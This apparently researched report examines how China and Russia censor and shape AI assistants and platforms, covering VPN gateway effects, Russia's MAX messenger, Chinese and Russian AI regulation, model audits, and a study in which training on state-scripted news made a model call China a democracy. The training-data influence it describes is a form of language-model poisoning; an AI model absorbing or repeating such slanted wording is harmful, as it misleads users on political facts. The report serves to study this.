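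But selective deletion can also become visible. During Shanghai's Covid lockdown in 2022, residents saw posts about food shortages vanish and cited the deletions as evidence that the government was failing. Since 2017, several governments have also made foreign companies easier to pressure by requiring them to appoint local staff. Ownership therefore matters mainly because it determines how much the state can threaten a company, and a foreign company with employees, advertisers and servers in the country is partly exposed to such threats.

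Pan's argument applies closely to AI assistants. The government can order a domestic developer to change how its assistant answers one question without changing anything else. It can only ask a foreign developer for such a change or block the whole product.

Blocking a service is more disruptive when people have nothing else to use. In *These 3 factors explain why the NBA and other companies struggle*, Pan and Roberts give the example of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. China blocked it in 2013 but relented after Chinese programmers demanded access, because no domestic site could replace it. China now has capable AI assistants of its own, so it can block foreign ones with little disruption. A state without its own assistants would face a problem like the one China had with GitHub.

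### Why free access changed little and a block changed more

People do not always want to get past a firewall. In an experiment with university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave two-thirds of the participants 18 months of free access to tools for doing so. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports about 1,400 participants, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* reports 1,800. During the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first through newsletters that introduced the sites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes.

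Fewer than 5% of students who had the tools but no encouragement used them to read foreign news. The encouraged students went from almost no time on the Chinese-language *New York Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with an average of 12.9 minutes for the newspaper's American subscribers. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and at the end 52% of the newly exposed students were still interested in paying for access.

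Reading foreign news also changed what these students believed. Compared with students who had not been exposed to it, they were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and reported 21% less trust in the Chinese government. They were also more pessimistic about the economy and 64% more likely to plan to study abroad.

Uncensored news spread only a little between roommates. When a student who read foreign sites knew about a sensitive event, a roommate who did not read them was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, put these results into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. However, they sampled Beijing university students and measured beliefs and plans, which may not lead to political action.

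On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, reportedly to stop pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) collected public Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad. The average number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards, so about 53% kept using Instagram.

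Many of these people had just installed a VPN. The app VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the Instagram block and the sixth the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. The range is wide because they had to guess how many users tag their location and how often they post.

People who get a VPN to reach one blocked site can also reach others. The number of people in mainland China joining Twitter rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. Interest in the protests probably did not cause the rise, because Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong or in the mainland during the first days of the protests. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day on Twitter they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views also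 rose for Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, although these data cover readers worldwide.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. The block reduced Instagram's use, but people who only wanted their photographs back also gained access to political news.

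The students and the Instagram users behaved differently because only the Instagram users had lost a service they used. Most students had never read the *New York Times* and did not miss it. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects to be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for getting round it. China may have understood the importance of timing, because it slowed Google from 2010 before blocking it completely in 2014. After the Instagram block, it also made VPNs harder to use.

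The same conditions should apply to AI assistants. China blocked ChatGPT before most people there used it regularly. If a government waits until students and office workers rely on a foreign assistant, blocking it would be more like blocking Instagram, and could lead millions of them to learn to use a VPN.

### Russia's route to MAX

Russia had strong domestic internet companies before the state tried to control them. Yandex led in search, and VKontakte, now called VK, was the main social network. Many Russians also used YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp. Pigman (2018), in *Reining in the Runet*, dates the state's effort to control the Russian internet to 2011 and 2012, when the Arab Spring and mass demonstrations at home alarmed the country's leaders.

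Russia did not build a Great Firewall. In *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance*, Kerr describes its approach as experimental, not always consistent or successful, and less focused on systematic technical censorship. In 2012 a law let officials block web pages without a court order. Pavel Durov, the founder of the social network VK, left the company and the country in 2014, saying he had refused to hand over data on Ukrainian protesters. In 2021 companies linked to Gazprom, which had taken over the television channel NTV twenty years earlier, gained control of VK.

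A data-localisation law that took effect in September 2015 required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers inside Russia, where the security services could more easily reach it. Russia blocked LinkedIn for breaking this law in 2016. Facebook and Twitter did not comply either, but Russia fined them and let them keep operating for several more years. LinkedIn had far fewer Russian users, so blocking it carried less political risk for the government.

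A 2019 "sovereign internet" law gave Russia more precise control over online services. It made network operators install equipment that lets the regulator slow or block a service centrally. In 2021 the regulator used this equipment to slow down Twitter.

The Russian government could also put pressure on foreign companies through their staff in the country. Supporters of Alexei Navalny had released a phone app that recommended the candidate most likely to defeat the ruling party in each district. Apple and Google removed it from their Russian app stores on 17 September 2021, the day voting began in the parliamentary election. According to press reports, officials had threatened to prosecute particular employees in Russia. A law passed that summer also required large foreign platforms to open offices in the country, which would have put more staff within the authorities' reach.

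Russia gave up much of this leverage after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram in March, and many Western companies closed their Russian operations, leaving the government fewer employees and less revenue to threaten. Russians had no equally good substitute for YouTube, and the government left it running until 2024, then slowed it down.

Russia then began replacing foreign messaging apps with a domestic one. It blocked Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and it has blocked Telegram on a large scale since March 2026. The domestic app is MAX, which VK launched in spring 2025. Sellers have had to install it on every new smartphone since September 2025, and Russians increasingly need it for government services, including registering a child at school.

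InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) describes nine weeks of tests in which researchers read MAX's traffic from inside the phone. MAX has no end-to-end encryption, so VK can read every message. VK can also turn on monitoring features for a single account from its servers without any change the user can see. When the researchers tried to send a message with a VPN running, the app displayed an instruction to turn off the VPN and would not let them continue. InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the state had used these capabilities against any particular person.

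MAX's VPN check works against the gateway effect. A Russian who installs a VPN to keep WhatsApp must switch it off to use MAX on the same phone, unless the VPN runs on the home router. Some people have responded by carrying several phones, according to *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (Reuters, in Ynetnews, 2026).

The campaign has moved many Russians from foreign messengers to MAX. Antipov (2026), in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, reported in June that WhatsApp and Telegram had lost nearly half their Russian audience. In July, MAX overtook Telegram as the messenger with the largest monthly reach in Russia (Vedomosti, *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России*, 2026). At the end of that month, the main mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data MAX uses (The Moscow Times, *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data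 Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger*, 2026).

By late September, 89 million people had registered with MAX. Alexei Klontsak, a digital affairs official in the region of Tatarstan, told the newspaper Vechernyaya Kazan that this was clearly a result of the restrictions, but that so many people would not use an inconvenient service. Registrations overstate use, since many people may open the app only when a school or government office requires it.

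Russia still depends on foreign companies for phones. In June 2026 Apple removed MAX from its App Store, saying it had to comply with sanctions, and the app's iPhone users stopped receiving alerts for calls and messages. Russia's digital minister said this affected more than 20 million people, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026). A domestic AI assistant that reaches its users through a foreign company's app store could lose them in the same way.

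### How foreign companies answered pressure

In 2006, Google opened a censored Chinese search engine that told users when results had been removed, which Chinese search engines did not usually do. In January 2010, after hackers in China broke into its systems, Google announced that it would stop censoring, and in March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. The think tank ITIF estimates that the withdrawal cost Google $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019, though the figure depends on how much of the market Google would have kept against Baidu. By 2018, Google was secretly developing another censored search engine for China, which it dropped after its employees protested.

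LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, launched a Chinese version in 2014 and agreed to censor it. In 2021 the Chinese regulator punished it for failing to control political posts, and LinkedIn hid the profiles of several foreign journalists and academics from Chinese users, which drew criticism in the United States. After several years of compliance, and now under pressure in both countries, LinkedIn closed its Chinese social network later that year. In 2023 it also closed the jobs app that had replaced the network.

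In smaller markets, companies have usually complied and stayed. In 2017 Vietnam's government pressed local companies to stop advertising on Facebook and YouTube. Two months later Facebook promised a separate channel for the government's removal requests, according to the technology news site Verdict. Such a channel speeds up the slow petitioning that Pan described. Vietnam went further in 2020, when its telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline, which made the site very slow. The servers came back after Facebook agreed to restrict more posts that the government considered hostile to the state.

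Turkey, which holds competitive elections on terms that favour the government, passed a law in 2020 requiring large platforms to appoint a local representative. Companies that refused faced fines, then a ban on selling advertisements in Turkey, and finally a cut of up to 90% in their bandwidth. YouTube agreed in December 2020, Facebook in January 2021 and Twitter in March 2021, after its advertising ban had begun. All three agreed before the bandwidth cuts. On the eve of the presidential election in May 2023, Twitter restricted some accounts in Turkey. Its owner, Elon Musk, said Turkey would otherwise have slowed down the whole service.

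India is a democracy, but its disputes with Twitter show how companies respond to methods that authoritarian states also use. During farmers' protests in February 2021, the government ordered Twitter to block hundreds of accounts. Twitter blocked some and restored them within hours. After officials threatened its employees with prison, it blocked accounts again, but refused to block journalists, activists and politicians. New rules that month required large platforms to employ compliance officers in India who could be personally prosecuted. Twitter challenged a set of blocking orders in court in 2022, but lost the following year and was fined.

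Companies limited these concessions by hiding content only in the country that objected. Apple, for example, hid the Taiwanese flag emoji from users in Hong Kong and Macau, according to NBR, an American research institute. This lets a company satisfy a government without changing the product for everyone else, and most users abroad never notice. A developer could do much the same with an AI assistant.

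The table compares past uses of the four responses. The evidence on domestic platforms is the strongest because researchers could observe what users did. The evidence on deals and legal pressure is mostly about what companies agreed to remove, with little on how that affected users.

| Response | Who used it, and when | Cost to the state | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | China, with officials posting as ordinary users; the leaked emails cover 2013–14 | Leaders find it harder to learn what people think | King and colleagues estimated 448 million posts a year but did not measure how readers reacted |
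| Domestic platforms, with foreign ones blocked | China, especially from 2009; Russia, with MAX, from 2025 | In China, the Instagram block pushed millions of people to use VPNs; in Russia, MAX lost its place in Apple's App Store | About half of Instagram's Chinese users left; fewer than 5% of Beijing students with free access alone read foreign news; MAX had the largest reach of any messenger in Russia by July 2026 |
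| Deals with foreign companies | China with Google (2006–10) and LinkedIn (2014–21); Vietnam with Facebook (2017) | Small, though the company may leave | Google and LinkedIn censored for four and seven years before they withdrew |
| Law and market access | Russia (2015–21), Turkey (from 2020) and India (from 2021) | Blocking or slowing a popular service angers its users; the threat fails once the company has left | Apple and Google removed the Navalny app on the day voting began; YouTube, Facebook and Twitter accepted Turkey's law within six months |

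## The case that states will rely on domestic assistants

Weibo and MAX gave the Chinese and Russian governments platforms whose owners they could command. Domestic AI assistants offer them the same control over a medium with fewer companies, where the companies' own products write the answers.

Roberts argues in her interview with Truex that authoritarian states will rely on domestic assistants. Social media split audiences among many sources, and assistants are bringing them back to a few, as in the early decades of television. Critics complained then that broadcasters had too much influence and were easy to co-opt. China can block ChatGPT and other foreign models and regulate the ones that remain. People with technical skills can still get around the block, but Roberts expects most people to use DeepSeek. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing supports this, because few students used free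 tools to read foreign news until the researchers encouraged them.

Pan goes further, arguing that people may come to write with the same few models they consult, so that an article and the answer summarising it both come from one company's product. Whoever controls that company would then have great influence over what people know.

Roberts does not know how long the concentration will last, and she thinks more competition between companies could loosen control. Competition would help users most if the government could not control some of the competitors. Ten Chinese assistants under one regulator give people only a limited choice of political answers.

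The case that states will rely on domestic assistants therefore depends on whether governments can make domestic models follow the official line and whether people will believe the models' answers.

### China's rules for assistants

China regulates AI assistants mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues. The article also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. These terms are too broad for a company to tell exactly which answers are illegal, so it has a reason to refuse more than the regulator would demand.

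Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing them to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing, and the total reached 611 by November 2025.

The filing process mainly tests whether a model is likely to violate the party's values, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. A company must submit a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it at least weekly after the service launches. Like a broadcasting licence, the filing lets a company operate, but it also obliges the company to keep adjusting its product as the news changes.

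The CAC also checks services after launch. Its specialist teams audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that Pan and Xu quote. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" and published some of the companies' corrections. BaiChuan, a model developer, stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, improved the software that recognises and blocks political and pornographic material.

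These reports come from the regulator, so they are better evidence of what it demanded than of how well the corrections worked. They may also serve as a warning to other companies, because a developer that reads about BaiChuan's data sources can clean up its own before anyone orders it to.

The CAC can fine companies or shut them down. Article 21 of the Measures applies existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to violations, so the government did not need new penalties for AI.

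In December 2025 the regulator drafted further rules for human-like services such as AI companions, which imitate a personality and hold emotional conversations. The draft extended the usual bans on political content to these services and also covered users who become dependent on a companion. People tell companions things they would not type into a search engine, which gives a government more reason to control companions.

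### How a company censors its own model

Companies can censor a model in its training data, in post-training or with an output filter, and most use some combination. *Punished for a Prompt*, an article in the Russian-language science publication T-invariant, explains the drawbacks of each method.

Removing a subject from the training data is the most thorough method. A model that has never read about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 cannot describe them, however someone phrases the question. But it may invent something plausible and false instead. This may be why a Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu note that errors like this can come from filtering or from a model's sparse knowledge, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

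Most developers therefore train on fuller data and correct the model afterwards, in post-training. Human raters mark its answers as good or bad, and further training makes the good kind more likely. The knowledge is still in the model, so a persistent user may be able to get it out.

An output filter is crude, but a company can change it in hours without retraining the model. T-invariant considers this speed essential in Russia, where the government keeps adding people to its list of "foreign agents" and institutions to its list of "undesirable" organisations. Retraining a model each time would be far too expensive. The filter also protects the developer from prosecution when the model would otherwise output something the law now forbids.

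Protests in the Chinese city of Jiangyou in August 2025 showed how quickly these controls can respond to events. Residents gathered because they thought officials had done too little about a violent case of school bullying, and police beat some of the protesters. By 5 August, Weibo was blocking searches about the incident. The China Media Project then asked several Chinese assistants about Jiangyou and other recent emergencies, using the companies' own websites.

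When the researchers entered "Jiangyou police", Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 refused immediately. DeepSeek's R1 began to write about the protests, and then the whole answer disappeared. The researchers gave Baidu's Ernie 4.5 a more pointed phrase, "Jiangyou police beat people". Chatbots normally produce text word by word, but Ernie's complete reply appeared at once, so someone had probably written it in advance. It called the phrase inaccurate, saying that police officers maintain order and protect people, and warned against spreading unverified information.

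The controls also had gaps. Chinese internet users had started to write "soy sauce", which in Chinese sounds like Jiangyou, to get past the censors. DeepSeek would not discuss the "soy sauce bullying incident", but Ernie and Kimi recognized the phrase and gave some information. ByteDance's Doubao described the bullying and then suggested talking about something else. DeepSeek and GLM refused to discuss the 2023 trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin and the activist Wang Jianbing, while Ernie and Doubao answered in detail. Kimi's account of a driver's attack on a crowd outside a primary school drew on articles that censors had since deleted from the messaging app WeChat.

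These results come from a few questions asked by a few researchers, and the assistants might have answered differently on another day. Still, we would expect such differences under delegated censorship, since each company writes its own keyword list and judges its own risks. Users benefit from these differences only if they know to try a second assistant, and someone who receives Ernie's denial has no particular reason to ask Kimi.

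A downloaded copy of a Chinese model avoids the weekly updates, but it also has no information about events after its training unless someone connects it to the web.

### What the audits measured

Pan and Xu made the most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models. They drew their 145 questions from three kinds of material that the Chinese government is known to suppress: events that censors had removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order.

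| Model | Year | Refused, in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five models from outside China | 2023–25 | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

Ranking the models by refusals alone would be misleading. BaiChuan refused most often but was rarely completely wrong, while DeepSeek refused less and gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

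Some of the wrong answers disputed the premise of the question. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and that citizens should obey the law. Others left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall. Pan and Xu argue that such replies do the most harm to people looking for basic facts, because well-informed users often ask these questions only to test the assistant.

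Pan and Xu also asked whether censored Chinese training data could explain the refusals without any decision by the companies. If it did, the language of the question should matter a great deal, because a model draws on different text when it works in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek and GPT-4o differed widely even on the same question in the same language, which suggests that the companies' choices matter more than the language of the training data.

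This reasoning is persuasive for refusals, which developers mostly create on purpose. It applies less to slant, which a model can absorb from its training text even if it never refuses a question. Language may well matter more there. Profile's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (2026), a news report on a Russian study of the cultural values in models' answers, reports that the language of the question influenced the answers more than the choice of model did. A government could thus get refusals from its own companies and a favourable tone from the text that its censors allowed.

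Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. Pan and Xu also tested the models through a programming interface, which may bypass controls that ordinary users face. When they tried the public versions by hand, some services deleted entire conversations, and they say that repeated sensitive questions could get a user's account suspended. The percentages may therefore understate the censorship in the apps.

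Newer tests, by the China Media Project on models from mid-2025 and in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, also show that Chinese assistants censor heavily. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models may have narrowed, since the commercial models in the Oversight Board's test often refused to criticise leaders in countries with restrictive speech laws. The Oversight Board's results are not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's, because the Board asked for criticism and Pan and Xu mostly asked for facts.

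### Russia's law on large models

Russia has chosen a looser system that relies more on rewards. Parliament's lower house passed its law on large foundation models in two days, on 7 and 8 July 2026, and the official portal published the signed version on 26 July. The first draft, from March, was harsher. It included provisions on liability for AI output and a ban on some foreign services, but lawmakers removed them after criticism from business and a presidential council on civil law, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

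The final law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its main purpose is to create two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". For both, a Russian company must develop the model, and the Russian state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality must control more than half of that company's votes. User requests must stay in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. The model must also comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

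A sovereign model has to be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may contain open-source foreign components, so a company can build one on China's Qwen or DeepSeek. This matters because almost all of Russia's major models are built on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that an industry source told the newspaper RBC in June that Sber's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. Yandex may also be seeking sovereign status, since in September it presented an experimental model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, which CNews described as sovereign.

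Parts of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). Denuo reports a transition period for existing systems until September 2032.

In Russia, a developer does not need sovereign or national status for its model to offer an assistant to the public. BFM's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported in August that the values test would be voluntary, and that passing it would open the way to state support and government contracts. The law also lets developers of sovereign and national models train on publicly available copyrighted works without permission. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) explains that the government may decide when only these models are allowed in sensitive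 areas such as state information systems. If ministers used this power widely, for example in schools or hospitals, the voluntary test would become nearly compulsory for any company that wanted those customers.

The digital ministry has since drafted rules for the test. The independent channel TV Rain found them on a government website and summarised them in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026). An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would examine the models at the federal government's expense. Developers would have to disclose each model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to it. The examiners would compare its answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges.

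Under the draft, the ministry would update and publish the test questions at most once a year. Developers could prepare their models for the published questions, and an annual test cannot cover a protest that began this week. China's weekly keyword lists are much better suited to a crisis. Russia's test seems suited to giving the state a say in the general outlook of the models it pays for.

Russian assistants already censor their answers. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), an introduction to an interview with the researcher Anna Ryzhova, reports that GigaChat and Alice refuse even innocent questions about Putin. T-invariant asked Alice about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel targeted in Russia's campaign against what the authorities call an "LGBT extremist organisation". Alice is likely to reply that it does not know enough about the book to discuss it. When users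 approach the subject indirectly, it may start to give a real answer before Yandex's filter stops it, so the model evidently has information about the book.

These refusals protect the companies but do little for officials who want AI to promote their views. At a conference on 26 November, Putin said that models trained on foreign values would convey those values to millions of people, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). He asked government bodies, research institutions and cultural organisations to digitise more material for training Russian models. Vedomosti reported that Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told political consultants a week later that the state should quickly build the ideology it wants to promote into AI.

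Rapoport estimated that more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. This seems to conflict with Mediascope's September figures, which put Alice well ahead of DeepSeek. Both could be right if many people use Alice alongside a foreign assistant, for instance Alice on Yandex's search page and ChatGPT for work. Rapoport is also an official calling for urgent action, which gives him a reason to prefer the more alarming number. If he is even roughly right, Russia has a popular domestic assistant but still lacks the control that Roberts describes, because too many people can compare its answers with those of foreign models.

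### Whether domestic assistants can persuade

Withholding an answer is easier than changing someone's mind. Experiments have shown that AI can change minds, at least for a while, and Pan and Xu cite two. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a version of GPT-4. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In *Biased AI can influence political decision-making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people use models with a deliberate partisan slant. Participants moved towards the model's position, even when their own party was on the other side.

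The second experiment is closer to what a government would want from a domestic assistant. In the first, the model argued against false beliefs, and the evidence supported it. An assistant defending a false official story would lack that advantage, though it might make up for this if users had no way to check its claims.

Pan doubts that such effects carry over to ordinary life. In an experiment, participants give their attention to one model for as long as the researchers ask. In a real election, people receive messages from many sources, and every candidate can use the same tools. More persuasive text does not give anyone more time to read it, so she is not sure that turnout or votes would change.

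People may also discount what they read. Pan notices that many comments under social media posts now ask whether AI made the posts. She mentions a theoretical model of politically funded media, which predicts that even fully rational readers will learn less because they can't be sure which reports to trust. Similarly, Truex found in unpublished research that Chinese readers of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, know it is propaganda and can still glean information from it by allowing for the bias.

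Roberts takes persuasion somewhat more seriously, and points to evidence that AI may write more persuasively than people do. But she says researchers have not found large effects so far from tailoring messages to individuals. Tailoring could still matter if it worked on a few important people, such as likely protest organisers, and a population-wide average would hide this effect. She also points out that if people stop reading social media and ask AI instead, a government would need to co-opt the AI itself to target them. The government has already done this with a domestic assistant.

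Pan's main objection depends on competition, so it is weakest in countries where the state has removed competitors. She accepts this, and says she would worry more about a few models under one actor's control than about many models arguing with one another. The history of radio mostly supports her, but Nazi broadcasts backfired in some places, so a monopoly on the news does not guarantee that listeners will agree.

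An assistant usually gives the official line only to people who ask about politics. A developer could work political messages into unrelated answers, but users would find that irritating, and those who noticed might trust the assistant less. The assistant is more likely to influence people who ask a factual question, get a smooth official answer and never learn that there was another.

Trust in assistants seems high enough for that to happen. Profile puts Russians' trust in AI at 92%, well above the share who said in an earlier survey that they trusted AI answers in search, probably because the questions differed. But people who say they trust an assistant may be thinking of its help with work or travel. Neither survey shows whether they would believe it about the war, and neither experiment tested citizens of an authoritarian state on an assistant from their own country.

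Comparison with foreign sources could undermine trust in domestic assistants, as it undermined trust in East German state television in 1989. A Russian can ask both Alice and ChatGPT about Bucha in a minute, while most people in China would have to get past the firewall first. Domestic assistants are therefore likely to persuade more people in China than in Russia, even if the Russian ones repeat the official line perfectly.

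## The case that states will shape what foreign models learn

A domestic assistant influences only the people who use it. Russians who prefer ChatGPT, Chinese speakers in Taiwan or Malaysia, and foreigners curious about either country get their answers from companies that Moscow and Beijing do not control.

A state may be able to influence the answers of foreign AI models, because its censorship and propaganda shape the text those models learn from. Developers need a lot of text in every language they want to serve, and they collect much of it from the open web. If most speakers of a language live under one authoritarian government, people elsewhere write too little to balance the official account, and any model that learns the language also learns that account. The government can have this influence without an agreement with the developer, legal power over the developer or engineers of its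 own.

The economics of publishing also help the state. Independent newspapers increasingly charge their readers, and some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their articles. State outlets depend less on paying readers, so their articles stay free to collect.

The influence is also hard to notice because an assistant can repeat a claim from the *People's Daily* without citing it. The Princeton sociologist Brandon Stewart says that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message" (quoted in Pierson and Wang 2026, *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*).

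### Official wording in the training data

Waight, Yang, Stewart and four colleagues tested this argument in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five of the studies focus on China, because the researchers could trace what the government there had written. They used two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media". The first holds 530,694 articles that newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022 on instructions from the central authorities, and the second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

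They looked for this material in CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that is one of the largest sources of training text. They scored each Chinese page by how much its five-word sequences overlapped with those in the state articles, from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical ones, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of the pairs of pages and articles. Among pairs just above that threshold, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

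About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages that mentioned national leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, and was highest for the plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

The matching pages are about 41 times as numerous as the pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, a figure that Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* emphasizes. But that comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia's text on other websites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they had searched for the state's, official wording was about 12 times as common.

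Most of the matching pages mixed official passages with other material, so the 1.64% is a share of pages, not of words. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a Chinese government or news site that the researchers could identify, so a developer that excluded all such sites would still collect most of the pages that carry the state's wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have trained on CulturaX, so the researchers also looked for traces of state media in the companies' own models. A model can sometimes complete a phrase that appeared many times in its training data. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages, such as copyright notices. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' completions with the original. The models reproduced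 between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so even 3% is good evidence that the data included the official phrases. It doesn't show what share of the data those phrases were. Models could also have learned a slogan from the many pages that repeat it, without being trained on the newspapers. The researchers tried to rule this out by also testing randomly chosen short paragraphs, and the models could reproduce some of those too.

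### Adding state news to a model

Finding official text in the training data does not prove that it changes a model's answers. The ideal test would be to train many large models on different mixtures of text, but that would cost far too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, with up to 64,000 Chinese documents.

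The researchers made several versions of a model. One was trained on news that the Chinese government had scripted, another on news from state-controlled media that the government had not scripted, covering similar topics in the same years, and a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. All the versions then received the same training, in English, in how to answer questions, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

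GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer almost 80% of the time after that model had been trained on only 6,400 scripted documents. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to Beijing, and scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democracy. The version trained on unscripted state news said that China is not an autocracy but a hybrid system, while the one trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

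The versions differed only in the text they were trained on, so the text must have caused these differences. Scripted and unscripted news covered similar events under the same censors, so the gap between their effects suggests that the government's own wording has an influence beyond the choice of topics.

The scripted news also changed answers in other languages. Outside the mainland's simplified Chinese, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share some of the characters or word fragments that a model processes, so what it learns in one partly carries over to the others. Text that Beijing publishes for its own citizens could influence what an assistant tells someone in Taipei.

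The experiment probably overstates the effect on commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on little other Chinese text to balance the news, and the news came last, when new documents have the most influence. An ordinary training run would mix the same articles with far more other material. The researchers call the result a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

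### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this in a preregistered experiment with GPT-3.5. They asked it 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects, each in both languages, and translated the answers so that readers could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs and chose the one more favourable to the government or leader in question. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time. For the other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

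A follow-up test used AI models as judges to cover more models and questions. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 69% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for each company's larger model, so the problem did not shrink as models improved. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear pattern. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, as we would expect if their training data included Chinese coverage of friendly governments.

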